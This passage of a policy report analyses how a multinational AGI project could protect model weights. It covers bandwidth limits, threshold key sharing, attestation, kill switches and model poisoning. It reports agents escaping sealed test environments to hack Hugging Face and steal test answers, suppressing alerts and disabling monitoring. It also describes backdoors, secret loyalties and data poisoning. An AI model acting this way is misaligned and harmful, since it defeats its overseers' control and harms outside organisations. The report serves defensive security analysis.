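All these figures depend on the assumed size of the model and amount of text per user. They also leave out images, video and long computer programs, which would use up the limit much faster. Thiergart and colleagues say the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the data centre. A joint project that answered questions from a few thousand officials would easily meet this condition, but one that promised cheap access to the population of every country in good standing would not.

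A thief could avoid interrupting the large service and drawing attention by using only a small part of its connection. If the thief could hide stolen data in 1% of the outgoing traffic, two terabytes would leave in 50 days. The draft calls for monitoring to detect such hidden data, but this defence again depends on somebody noticing it.

The project could reduce the traffic by doing more work inside the enclave. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the enclave could delete these and send only the answer. For research, the strongest model could send out a short plan and leave a weaker model outside to write the code. Both measures would let the project set a lower traffic limit for the same number of users, though careful users often want to check the reasoning.

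The limit should also account for thieves who shrink the weights before sending them. Storing each number less precisely could cut a two-terabyte file to half a terabyte, perhaps with some loss of quality. Sending it would then take about 19 months instead of six years at 10 kilobytes a second, and less than a week at one megabyte a second.

A slow connection does very little to protect algorithmic secrets. A 1,000-word description of a new training method is about six kilobytes, and someone could send it out in under a second at the strictest limit in the table. RAND found that protecting such secrets would affect remote work, travel and communication, and that some of the measures might need government support and years of preparation.

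The limit also works only if nobody can carry the data out. Memory cards the size of a fingernail can now hold two terabytes. The draft allows encrypted drives for transfers that exceed the limit, so the doors, escorts and two-person rule have to protect the weights at least as well as the slow connection does.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a stricter design for an SL5 building that would run a finished model but not train one. RAND claims that the building is possible today with proven technologies, several years before the task force's target date. The two estimates are compatible because training involves constant changes to software and data, while a finished model can run for months on a system that nobody alters.

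The design divides the data centre into separate parts, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the others. Some connections between the parts would be data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. For example, a fibre-optic cable can have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so a hacker cannot reverse the flow. Any such service needs at least one outbound path to send answers to users. A diode on that path would keep attackers from using it to get in, but would not stop stolen data from leaving with the answers.

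The parts would exchange messages under formally verified protocols, which are sets of rules mathematically proven to have certain properties, for example that no sequence of messages can make one part release the weights. This is much stronger than testing, which can only try some of the possible sequences. The protection still depends on the engineers having listed the right properties and on the hardware behaving as they assumed.

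RAND acknowledges that operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached similar restrictions by working backwards from the losses an AI data centre most needs to prevent. They chose a special-purpose facility that runs intermittently and tolerates delays, with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site. They saw limited promise in the usual approach of starting with a general-purpose data centre and adding controls.

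These restrictions would make an AGI much less useful. It could not browse the web or work inside a ministry's computer systems, and its operators could not quickly fix a flaw in how it behaved. RAND recommends such buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A joint project could use one to run its AGI for the members' most sensitive questions, and run weaker models for everyone else at a less protected site. The weights would still be no safer than the site where the project trained the AGI, because they could be stolen from there.

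### Gaps in the existing standards

Most AI data centres follow security standards written for other kinds of computing. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared the most widely used of these standards with the needs of a centre that trains advanced models. It found that many of their controls remain essential, but identified six areas where the standards fall short.

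One gap is traffic inside the building. Standard defences inspect data as it enters or leaves, but during training, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data, often with no point where a security tool could inspect it. Another is checkpoints, the portable copies of a half-trained model that engineers save regularly so that a breakdown does not force them to start again. The standards do not protect these copies well enough. The think tank also found weak coverage of the systems that administrators use to manage the machines, of hardware and its built-in software, and of electronic emissions. Responding to an attack is also a problem, because stopping a training run to investigate wastes very expensive computing time.

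The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a similar conclusion in July. Its draft for public comment, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), says that AI data centres still lack established standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. It singles out attacks on firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a machine. A hacker who alters firmware can keep access even after the operating system is completely reinstalled. The draft also warns that hardware in the largest centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. This is a practical obstacle to the nearly empty building that Comer and Young recommend, because unless someone replaces the broken parts, the centre has to run on fewer and fewer chips.

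NIST's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate effort. Work on more complete standards has begun. NIST (2026) scheduled talks for a July workshop on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for the lower SL3. The task force has written its requirements as additions to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, as the Foundation for American Innovation recommended.

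Guo and Tomlinson also describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator wants to protect the machines from both. In a joint project, a single government could have all three roles. Japan, for instance, might send confidential questions to the AGI, own part of it and host one of its data centres. It would want strict privacy for its questions, while the other members would want to watch closely what its technicians did in the building. The think tank's study avoids this problem by considering only data centres with one owner and one user, and says that other forms of ownership make the analysis much more complicated.

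### One enclave and several countries

The draft SL5 standard conflicts with plans to spread a joint project's computing power across several countries, as MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would do among its founding members. The standard requires each weight enclave to be inside a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. The project could have an enclave in each founding country, but these enclaves could not easily train one model together.

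If a model were trained at two sites, each site would calculate changes to the weights and send them to the other. A full set of changes can be as large as the weights, and ordinary training repeats the exchange many thousands of times. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model in nearly real time. Under a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, one exchange of two terabytes would take six years.

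The draft's alternative is to carry encrypted drives between the sites, perhaps once a day. Two terabytes a day averages about 23 megabytes a second, which is fast enough to be useful, but a 100-day training run would allow only about 100 exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues call this idea speculative and ask for better ones. They also leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If someone can, a later version of the standard could loosen the rule. Otherwise, a joint project will probably have to train each model in one place.

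That place would most likely be the United States, which would have half the chips. The other members would receive the finished weights by courier and run the model on their own chips. The United States would always have the newest model first, if only by a few days, and could delay a shipment during a dispute. Members could rotate the training between countries, but they would then need several sites large enough for a full training run, each idle or doing other work much of the time.

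Copies in several countries also weaken the limit on outbound data. If nine members each had an enclave with the same weights and a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, an attacker who got into all nine could take a different ninth of the weights from each and have the full set in about eight months instead of six years. The project would need to divide one limit among all the enclaves, so each new site would leave every enclave less capacity for answering members. The extra copies would not help an attacker who could enter only one enclave, but all nine would probably run the same software and share its flaws.

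*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the American research institute Brookings, argues that policy should settle which assets and workloads American companies can place in which countries, and on what conditions. A joint project could apply the same test to its own members. It might keep the newest weights at one or two sites and give the others work that does not need them, such as preparing training data or running older models. Members given only this lesser work might reasonably question whether the project was worth funding.

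Spreading the sites out helps availability. On 1 March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that this caused outages across the region. Windowless rooms and interlocking doors offer little protection against a missile, so a project that kept its whole system in a single enclave could lose everything within hours, however well the enclave was guarded. A copy of the system in another country could allow the project to continue working.

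Some of the draft's rules would suit a joint project better than a company. The draft requires only that the two encryption devices come from different manufacturers, so two American firms would qualify. A joint project could pair an American device with a German one, so that neither government could read the traffic just by exploiting a secret weakness in its own country's device. The two-person rule could also require people from different countries, though each site would then need many more staff.

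Supplier rules would be harder to agree on. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by IAPS, another American think tank, proposes that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage purchases from China. That rule would make little sense for a project that hoped to have China as a shareholder. Even without China, each member would distrust different companies, and excluding every distrusted company might leave no suppliers.

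The most serious mismatch is that Thiergart and colleagues treat the host government as a source of help, offering better background checks and encryption devices that only it and its contractors can get, while in a joint project that government is also a possible thief. Its soldiers could walk past the guards and work on the machines for months. The only remaining protection would then be in the chips themselves, which under the draft might erase their secrets when they detected tampering. Today's commercial chips are not designed to protect against physical attack.

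### The AI system as an insider

An AGI would already be inside all of these barriers. Thiergart and colleagues treat the risk that a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the building as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect the defences against spies to help, but their first version contains no measures specifically against the model. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents among the insiders, and the press had already reported an example by the time NIST published their draft.

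On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing how well two models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that nobody had instructed them to do this. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that nobody at OpenAI knew about it for several days.

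Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report, which found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator powers over part of its cloud infrastructure. Hugging Face said that the attackers accessed five customer datasets but no other models or data that customers use.

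OpenAI slowed its development of new models, delayed the release of one called Astra and promised more isolated test environments with closer monitoring. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation, and on 16 November California sued. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claims that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. No court has yet ruled on these claims. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The reply has some support, because Anthropic checked its own records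 after the attack and found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, beginning as early as April.

In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, objected to describing the models as having gone rogue. He said the system had done what it was asked to do and had cheated. He is probably right about these models, but a model that breaks through barriers to get a good test score is as hard to contain as one that is trying to escape. OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged this conduct, since models had sometimes received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment.

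OpenAI's test environment was far below SL5, so the incident does not show that the draft standard would fail. The draft's secure network has no internet connection, so models that broke out of a test there would have had no route to Hugging Face, but they could still have done damage inside the network. The draft allows a company's most capable models to design and run experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, much like the one the OpenAI models left. A model that escaped from one would reach the rest of the secure network, where the researchers keep their unpublished methods. In a joint project, this network might extend to offices in nine countries.

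The incident also shows why a limit built into hardware is worth its inconvenience. A slow connection restricts agents even if staff do not act on an alert or the monitoring is switched off, and no agent can speed it up by changing the software. On 27 June, weeks before the attack became public, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. In October the company reported that agents in use inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

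The rule that only signed code may run in an enclave gives weaker protection against the model, because it depends on the people who sign a program understanding what it does. A model that does most of the research will also write much of the code, faster than people can read it, so the signers may rely on another model to check it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could write code specifically to deceive such an AI reviewer, and a capable model could presumably do the same.

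The model could also affect the outside world without moving its weights. At 10 kilobytes a second, it could still send more than 1,600 words every second, easily enough to mislead the officials who rely on its advice or persuade one of them to help it.

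## Can the weights be locked so that no single country can use them?

Old, simple and reliable cryptographic methods can make a stored copy of the weights useless to any single member country. A running copy is much harder to protect, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. If a host country's soldiers seized a running data centre, the weights there would already be decrypted.

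### Sharing a secret

An encryption key is a large number, typically 32 bytes long no matter how large the file is. Anyone with both the key and the encrypted weights can decrypt the weights, so a joint project has to decide who keeps the key. A single keeper could lose or misuse it, but giving every member a copy would create more places to steal it from.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir, a cryptographer, found a way for each person to carry a single number instead. His method is a threshold scheme, in which a set number of key holders must act together to unlock something.

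The scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the line's height at *x* = 0, and each person receives its height at a different nonzero value of *x*. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2.

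| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First (*x* = 1) | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| Second (*x* = 2) | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 | 2 |
| Third (*x* = 3) | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 | 5 |

If the first and second holders meet, they see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. The second and third holders see a change of 3 in one step, and going back two steps from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The first and third holders see a change of −5 over two steps, which equals 6 modulo 11, so each step is again 3 and they also get 7.

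One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line has height 10 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Exactly one line fits each of the 11 possible secrets, and all 11 secrets are equally likely, so a faster computer would not help.

A real scheme uses a prime number larger than any possible key. To require six people instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine, and five shares then reveal nothing about the key.

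Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" says that the founders would each receive "parts" of the encrypted weights, which could mean two things. If the project splits the key, each founder holds a 32-byte share, and complete copies of the encrypted file can be stored in several countries. If it cuts the encrypted file into nine pieces, nobody can use the model without all nine. Each piece of a two-terabyte model would be about 220 gigabytes, and any founder who lost or withheld one would block the other eight. MacAskill suggests Shamir's method for splitting a key as one option, so he probably means the first arrangement.

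The project could also apply the method to the weights themselves. Each share would then be as large as the original, so nine shares would take up 18 terabytes, which is cheap to store. The weights would remain secret even if someone, perhaps an AI, found a way to break the encryption.

The dealer who draws the curve knows the secret, so the founders would not want one country's engineer in that role. They could have a sealed device generate the key and print only the shares, or they could create the key jointly by a method that never reveals the whole of it to anyone. Shamir also points out that the dealer can issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new curve. A spy who stole three shares before the change and three after it could not combine the old ones with the new. The project could also expel a founder by issuing new shares only to the others, as long as they destroyed their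 old ones.

### Six of nine founders

Under MacAskill's rule, any six of the nine founders could unlock the weights. Suppose that over some period, a thief has a 10% chance of getting each founder's share, independently of the others. The chance of getting exactly six is 84 × 0.1^6 × 0.9^3, since there are 84 ways to choose six founders from nine. Adding the much smaller chances of getting seven, eight or nine brings the thief's chance of getting enough shares to unlock the weights to about 0.006%, or one in 16,000.

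The same rule creates a risk of lockout, because if four shares are lost or withheld, the remaining five are too few to unlock the weights. If, for illustration, each founder independently has a 10% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing at least four is about 0.8%. The table shows how changing the rule reduces one risk but increases the other.

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief can unlock the weights | Chance that the founders cannot |
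|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | Almost zero |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5% |
| 9 of 9 | Almost zero | 61% |

The International Association for Cryptologic Research locked itself out this way in 2025. Its online election required all three trustees to contribute a key to reveal the result, and *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that one of them lost his. Nobody could compute the outcome, so the association had to hold a second election (IACR, 2025). The second election required only two of the three keys, which protects against a lost key but lets two trustees collude.

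Requiring six of the nine shares is a reasonable compromise if a stolen AGI would be worse than one that is temporarily unavailable. A lockout could end if someone persuaded a reluctant founder or found a missing share. The project could regularly check that every founder still has its share, and replace any missing ones before a fourth is lost.

The calculation assumes that the founders fail independently, but the five members of the Five Eyes might well use similar equipment. If a thief had the same 10% chance of getting all five of their shares, and otherwise got none of them, the risk of theft would rise more than 500-fold, to 3.4%. The thief would then need only one more share, from the Netherlands, Germany, Japan or South Korea. If the five also lost either all of their shares or none, the risk of lockout would be about 10%.

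Founders might also work together deliberately. The Five Eyes countries would need only one chip-making country to unlock the weights, and the four chip-making countries could block everyone else if they all withheld their shares. The United States could not unlock the weights alone, but it might threaten to withdraw troops from a founder that refused its request, or to impose tariffs on it, and a share given under threat would work like any other.

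Shamir's method can give some founders more shares than others. Suppose the United States received four shares and the other eight founders received one each, and any eight shares could unlock the weights. The United States would then need four partners, and the others could act without it only if all eight agreed. This split would be closer to the project's voting terms, but a thief who broke into one American office could get half of the shares needed.

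### Why a running system is open

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques electronically. Three executives insert their cards, and a machine rebuilds the secret key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so the key is exposed only for a moment. But an AGI uses its weights to produce every word, so in a busy data centre they would stay unlocked day and night. Thiergart and colleagues accept that data must be unencrypted during computation, and warn that this makes the processing cores a target for physical attack.

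Suppose six founders unlock the weights on Monday, and the host country's army seizes the building on Tuesday. The army then has a working AGI for as long as the power stays on, without needing any key shares. The other founders' refusal to cooperate matters only at the next restart.

The army might not need the founders' help with a restart either. Engineers have to load the weights onto a replacement whenever a chip fails, which happens daily in the largest data centres. They could hardly ask six governments for permission each time, so a server inside the weight enclave would probably keep the key ready. Anyone who could extract the key from that server would no longer need the founders' permission.

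The lock also doesn't protect against copies made before anyone applied it. Training produces the weights unencrypted, and no cryptographic test can prove that nobody kept a copy. If the United States trained the model, the other eight founders would need inspectors in the building throughout training to be confident that their shares controlled the only copy.

### Chips that prove what they are running

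The most practical way to protect a running system is to keep the unlocked weights inside chips that the host cannot read. This relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which device and software are running. The chip's maker gives each chip its own secret key and uses the company's root key to sign a certificate that the chip is genuine. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its software and signs it.

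Each founder's computer would check the certificate and compare the fingerprint with that of a program the founders had approved. If both were correct, it would send its share, encrypted so that only that chip could read it. Once six shares had arrived, the chip would rebuild the key internally and unlock the weights. The approved program could block export of the weights and respond only to people with valid logins, so soldiers in the building would gain little by trying to use the system from there. The host would still have its own members' logins, though the program could limit each country's use.

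All this depends on the chip resisting attack by whoever holds it. In the TEE.fail attack, published in 2025, a group of mainly American academics used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. An army that captured a data centre would have far better equipment and as much time as it wanted.

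The maker's root key is an even bigger problem for a joint project. Someone who controlled it could sign a certificate for a chip that did not exist. A program on an ordinary computer could then pose as a secure chip, and the founders would send it their shares without noticing. Nvidia, which certifies its own AI chips, is an American company, and the US government might secretly order it to help. A lock meant to restrain the United States should not depend on an American company alone to decide which chips are genuine.

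The founders could instead keep their own list of approved chips. Inspectors from several countries would watch each chip being installed, have it generate a new secret key, and record the matching public key. The founders would send shares only to chips on the list, so a forged certificate would be useless. The list would not protect against a backdoor that the maker or its government had built into the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a backdoor could bypass every other protection.

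Inspectors could take some chips apart to look for backdoors. If 1% of a large shipment had been altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. But if only one chip in 10,000 had been altered, the chance would be about 3%. The inspectors would also have to recognise a tiny change among billions of transistors. The founders could reduce the danger by buying from makers in several countries, but this would be hard for the most advanced AI chips, which are mostly American designs made in Taiwan.

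### Computing on divided weights

With multi-party computation, the founders never have to unlock the weights. They split the weights into shares and compute on the shares directly, so no computer ever holds the whole model. Anyone who seized one country's data centre would get only a share that is useless on its own.

Holders can easily add two secrets without seeing either one. In the earlier example, the secret 7 had the shares 10, 2 and 5. A second secret, 2, could have the shares 3, 4 and 5, from the line 2 + *x*. Each holder adds its two shares modulo 11, which gives 2, 6 and 10. These lie on the line 9 + 4*x*, so any two holders can recover 9, the correct sum.

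Multiplication is harder because the products of the holders' shares lie on a curve instead of a line, so two points are no longer enough to recover the answer. The holders have to exchange messages to get back to a line before they go on. With a six-of-nine rule, multiplying produces a curve that takes eleven points to determine, and there are only nine founders. The simple method would work for a five-of-nine rule if all nine took part every time, but a six-of-nine rule needs more elaborate, slower methods.

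An AI model does many multiplications, so it requires many messages. Light in an optical fibre takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel from London to Wellington. If a model had 100 layers and needed ten exchanges per layer, each token would take more than a minute and a half, and a 500-word answer would take about 17 hours. PUMA, a research system published in 2023, took about five minutes per token to run a model with seven billion weights, even with its computers close together. A two-terabyte model might have about 300 times as many weights. Later systems are faster, but still far too slow for an AGI with many users.

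Putting all nine computers in one building would remove the delays caused by distance, but it would also let the host country seize all nine shares at once, which the method is meant to prevent. For now, multi-party computation is useful mainly for small jobs. For example, six founders could jointly sign a program that is allowed to run in the weight enclave, without assembling the signing key in one place.

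### Tamper response and kill switches

A project that cannot keep an army out can try to make sure the army captures nothing useful. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that chips or their casings could contain sensors that detect drilling, unusual temperatures or voltage changes, and erase the keys and weights in response. Small devices that guard banking keys already work this way, but an AI data centre has many thousands of hot chips that technicians must constantly cool, repair and replace.

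False alarms would be common but not disastrous, because six founders could reload the weights from an encrypted copy. The more serious weakness is that a host could buy the same chips and practise on them for years. The host could also use the system without tampering with the hardware, which the sensors would not detect.

A kill switch addresses that case by letting founders abroad stop a system that still works. If the switch relied on a stop signal, the host could block it by cutting the cable. Instead, the chips should need regular permission to keep running, as in Bostrom's scheme of signed messages, and should erase the weights when permission expires. The chips would also need their own tamper-resistant clocks, or the host could falsify the time so that permission never expired.

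If each permission lasted 24 hours, a host that seized the AGI just after a renewal could use it for a full day. The 600 copies that could run on 10,000 chips would do 14,400 hours of work in that time, about as much as eight people do in a year, and more if they worked faster than people. Ten-minute permissions would give the host much less time, but a short internet outage could then stop the project.

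A kill switch can also be used for sabotage. If each of nine founders could stop the system alone, and each had an independent 10% chance of misusing its switch or losing control of it to a hacker, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 61%. If stopping the system required four founders, the chance would fall to 0.8%. Requiring six of the nine to approve each renewal would have the same effect, because any four could then stop the system by withholding approval.

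MacAskill thinks the United States might reject kill switches controlled by others. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. This would limit the damage that one hacked or angry government could do, but it would also weaken the protection. If the chips were divided in proportion to the planned equity, the eight smaller founders could together destroy only 15% of them, and the United States could keep using its own.

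In August 2025 Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because it was trying to reassure Chinese customers, but the technical worry is sound. If every chip shared the same switch, a flaw in it could let one attacker stop all of them. A switch that temporarily withholds permission is therefore much safer than one that physically destroys the hardware, provided encrypted copies of the weights survive elsewhere.

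### The internet's root key

The internet already depends on a secret key that people from different countries help to guard. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the addresses of computers. DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a computer check that these addresses are genuine, and all the signatures trace back to one root key. IANA, the organisation that manages the DNS root, keeps this key in special devices at two sites in the United States.

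IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate a device. Five of seven people must combine their shares to recover the key that protects the backups, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. None of these people may be affiliated with the organisations that run the root.

The officers visit about four times a year for a scripted ceremony. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the 12 August ceremony had a four-hour slot and was held mainly to sign the keys for the last quarter of the year. IANA broadcast it live and published the script, logs and camera footage. It can be this open because the keys are the only secret in the procedure. A joint project could film its founders unlocking the weights, but it could hardly publish what the AGI did afterwards.

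The ceremonies have also shown how threshold schemes fail in practice. On 11 February 2020, a day before a planned ceremony, a safe at the Californian site would not open. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes how a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, while the staff worried that the officers would have to fly home. *Drilling for the KSK* (APNIC, 2020), an account by one of the officers, says that three of them were able to stay, the minimum needed to activate the device.

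Two months later, the pandemic stopped most of them from travelling. Four officers sent their credentials to staff in Los Angeles, who stood in for them. The staff signed nine months of keys instead of three, in case they could not meet again soon. Davies, who runs IANA, called the scattering of roles around the world "basically your worst enemy" in such an emergency. The decision was sensible and everyone could watch it, but for one afternoon a single organisation held credentials that four independent people were supposed to hold. Founders of a joint project would be tempted to do the same in a war or an epidemic, when they would also have the most reason to distrust one another.

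The officers could not physically stop the operator even in normal times. APNIC explains that the smart cards that activate the devices stay in deposit boxes at the site, and the officers carry only the keys to the boxes. IANA has drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned. The cards' PIN adds no protection, because the public policy sets it to 11223344 for every card. Davies says the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace a root key it knows is compromised.

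IANA also replaces the key routinely. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that a new key took over on 11 October 2026 and sets out a plan to change it about every three years. A joint project could not make stolen weights useless by replacing them, so detecting a theft would be much less useful than preventing it.

The root key is also locked away nearly all the time. The policy requires enough officers to be present whenever a device is active, which is manageable for one afternoon. For an AGI in constant use, representatives of six founders would have to be in the building day and night. Staffing six posts around the clock would take at least 25 people, and more to cover holidays and illness. That would be a small expense for a project of this size, but six representatives could not stop an army.

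### Locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for guarding against a host country is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Around 1960 the United States was placing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, says American officials wanted the locks partly to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon". In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered them for all the weapons under NATO commands, whether the troops were American or not.

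The locks had not yet been installed on the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962. Turkey controlled the missiles but not their warheads. Kennedy had the American commander ordered to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. The order was a kind of kill switch, but it relied on soldiers near the missiles being willing and able to carry it out.

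Turkey tested the arrangement again in 2016. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports of about 50 American bombs at the Incirlik air base. After a failed coup in July, the Turkish government arrested several senior officers from the base and cut its power for nearly a week. Underground vaults, fences, American guards and, reportedly, permissive action links protected the bombs, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The episode showed how quickly a host can disrupt a foreign installation that it has promised to accommodate. It did not test the locks, since there is no sign that Turkey tried to take the bombs.

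A stolen nuclear bomb would still have been locked, and the designers meant the lock to be very hard to bypass. According to Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who studied these locks, one designer compared bypassing one to removing a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". A bomb stays locked except perhaps for a few minutes before it is used, while an AGI is useful only when it is unlocked. The United States also owned the bombs, made the locks and kept the codes, and it used the locks to restrain its allies. A joint project would need to restrain the United States too, so the other founders would have to check the locks or build some of them.

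The project could copy these precedents more closely by running its most capable model only in scheduled sessions and using weaker models for everyday questions. Representatives of six founders would bring their shares, watch the work, and see the chips erase the weights at the end. With one eight-hour session a week, the weights would be unlocked about 5% of the time. A host could still send its army during a session, so the representatives would need a button that erased the weights before the soldiers reached the machines.

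## Could someone secretly make the system serve one country?

Key shares and kill switches control who can run the model, but not what the model has learned to do. Six founders could unlock the weights together, as the rules required, and still run a system that secretly favoured one of them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists among its aims that no single country should end up controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A country that secretly changed the model during training could gain much of that control without stealing anything, while the other members kept paying for the system.

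### Kinds of tampering

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks of this kind into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, for example slower or less accurate. Subversion makes it serve someone other than its legitimate controllers, and it comes in several forms. A systematic bias is a consistent slant, such as towards one government's view of events. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person, company or country, known as the principal.

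These forms differ in how often the behaviour appears and in how much the model decides for itself.

| Type | When it appears | What the model does | Example in a joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Usually all the time | Performs worse | The AGI makes more mistakes in chip design |
| Systematic bias | Whenever a subject comes up | Tilts its answers one way | Trade advice regularly suits one member |
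| Backdoor | Only after a trigger | Takes a fixed action | A code word removes the limits on one user |
| Narrow secret loyalty | In one kind of situation | Chooses its words to help the principal | Ministers in a border dispute get advice that suits the other side |
| Broad secret loyalty | Whenever it sees an opportunity | Makes and carries out its own plans | The AGI builds the same loyalty into its successor |

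Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic bias the least worrying form of subversion, because testers can find it by asking many questions about sensitive subjects. They consider a broad secret loyalty the most dangerous in the long run. They judged that models did not yet have the awareness and independence for it, but might soon.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why a broad loyalty could last. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a loyal model can pass its loyalty on to each new generation in turn, so the attacker would need to succeed only once.

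### Points of attack

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from trillions of words, mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish text there, so an attacker can try to put harmful material into the training data without access to the project. This is called data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this in 2025 by placing text in public collections of code. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. An outsider can't be sure that a developer will collect the planted text or keep it. A member of a joint project would have a better chance, because the project might ask it for government records or technical manuals, perhaps in a language that few of the other members' reviewers could read.

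The next stage is fine-tuning, in which developers shape the model's behaviour with a smaller set of chosen examples. Most of these examples are private, so an attacker usually needs help from an employee or contractor, but can then place poisoned examples much more precisely. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check fine-tuning data less carefully than data from the web.

Someone could also alter the training code, which determines what data the model trains on and which answers earn a reward. They could also tamper with software from outside suppliers. The danger continues after release because every update involves more training. An attacker might also skip the training and replace the approved weights with a different file. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) says this is probably the easiest method where developers do not reliably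 prevent it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, though foreign spies are also a concern. Leaders can often override security controls and give a plausible reason for unusual access. In the proposed "Intelsat for AGI", many of these leaders would work for an American contractor, and the US government would run the project from day to day. The other eight founders would therefore need safeguards against the same people who were responsible for the system's security.

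### A few hundred documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase immediately followed by gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the trained model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

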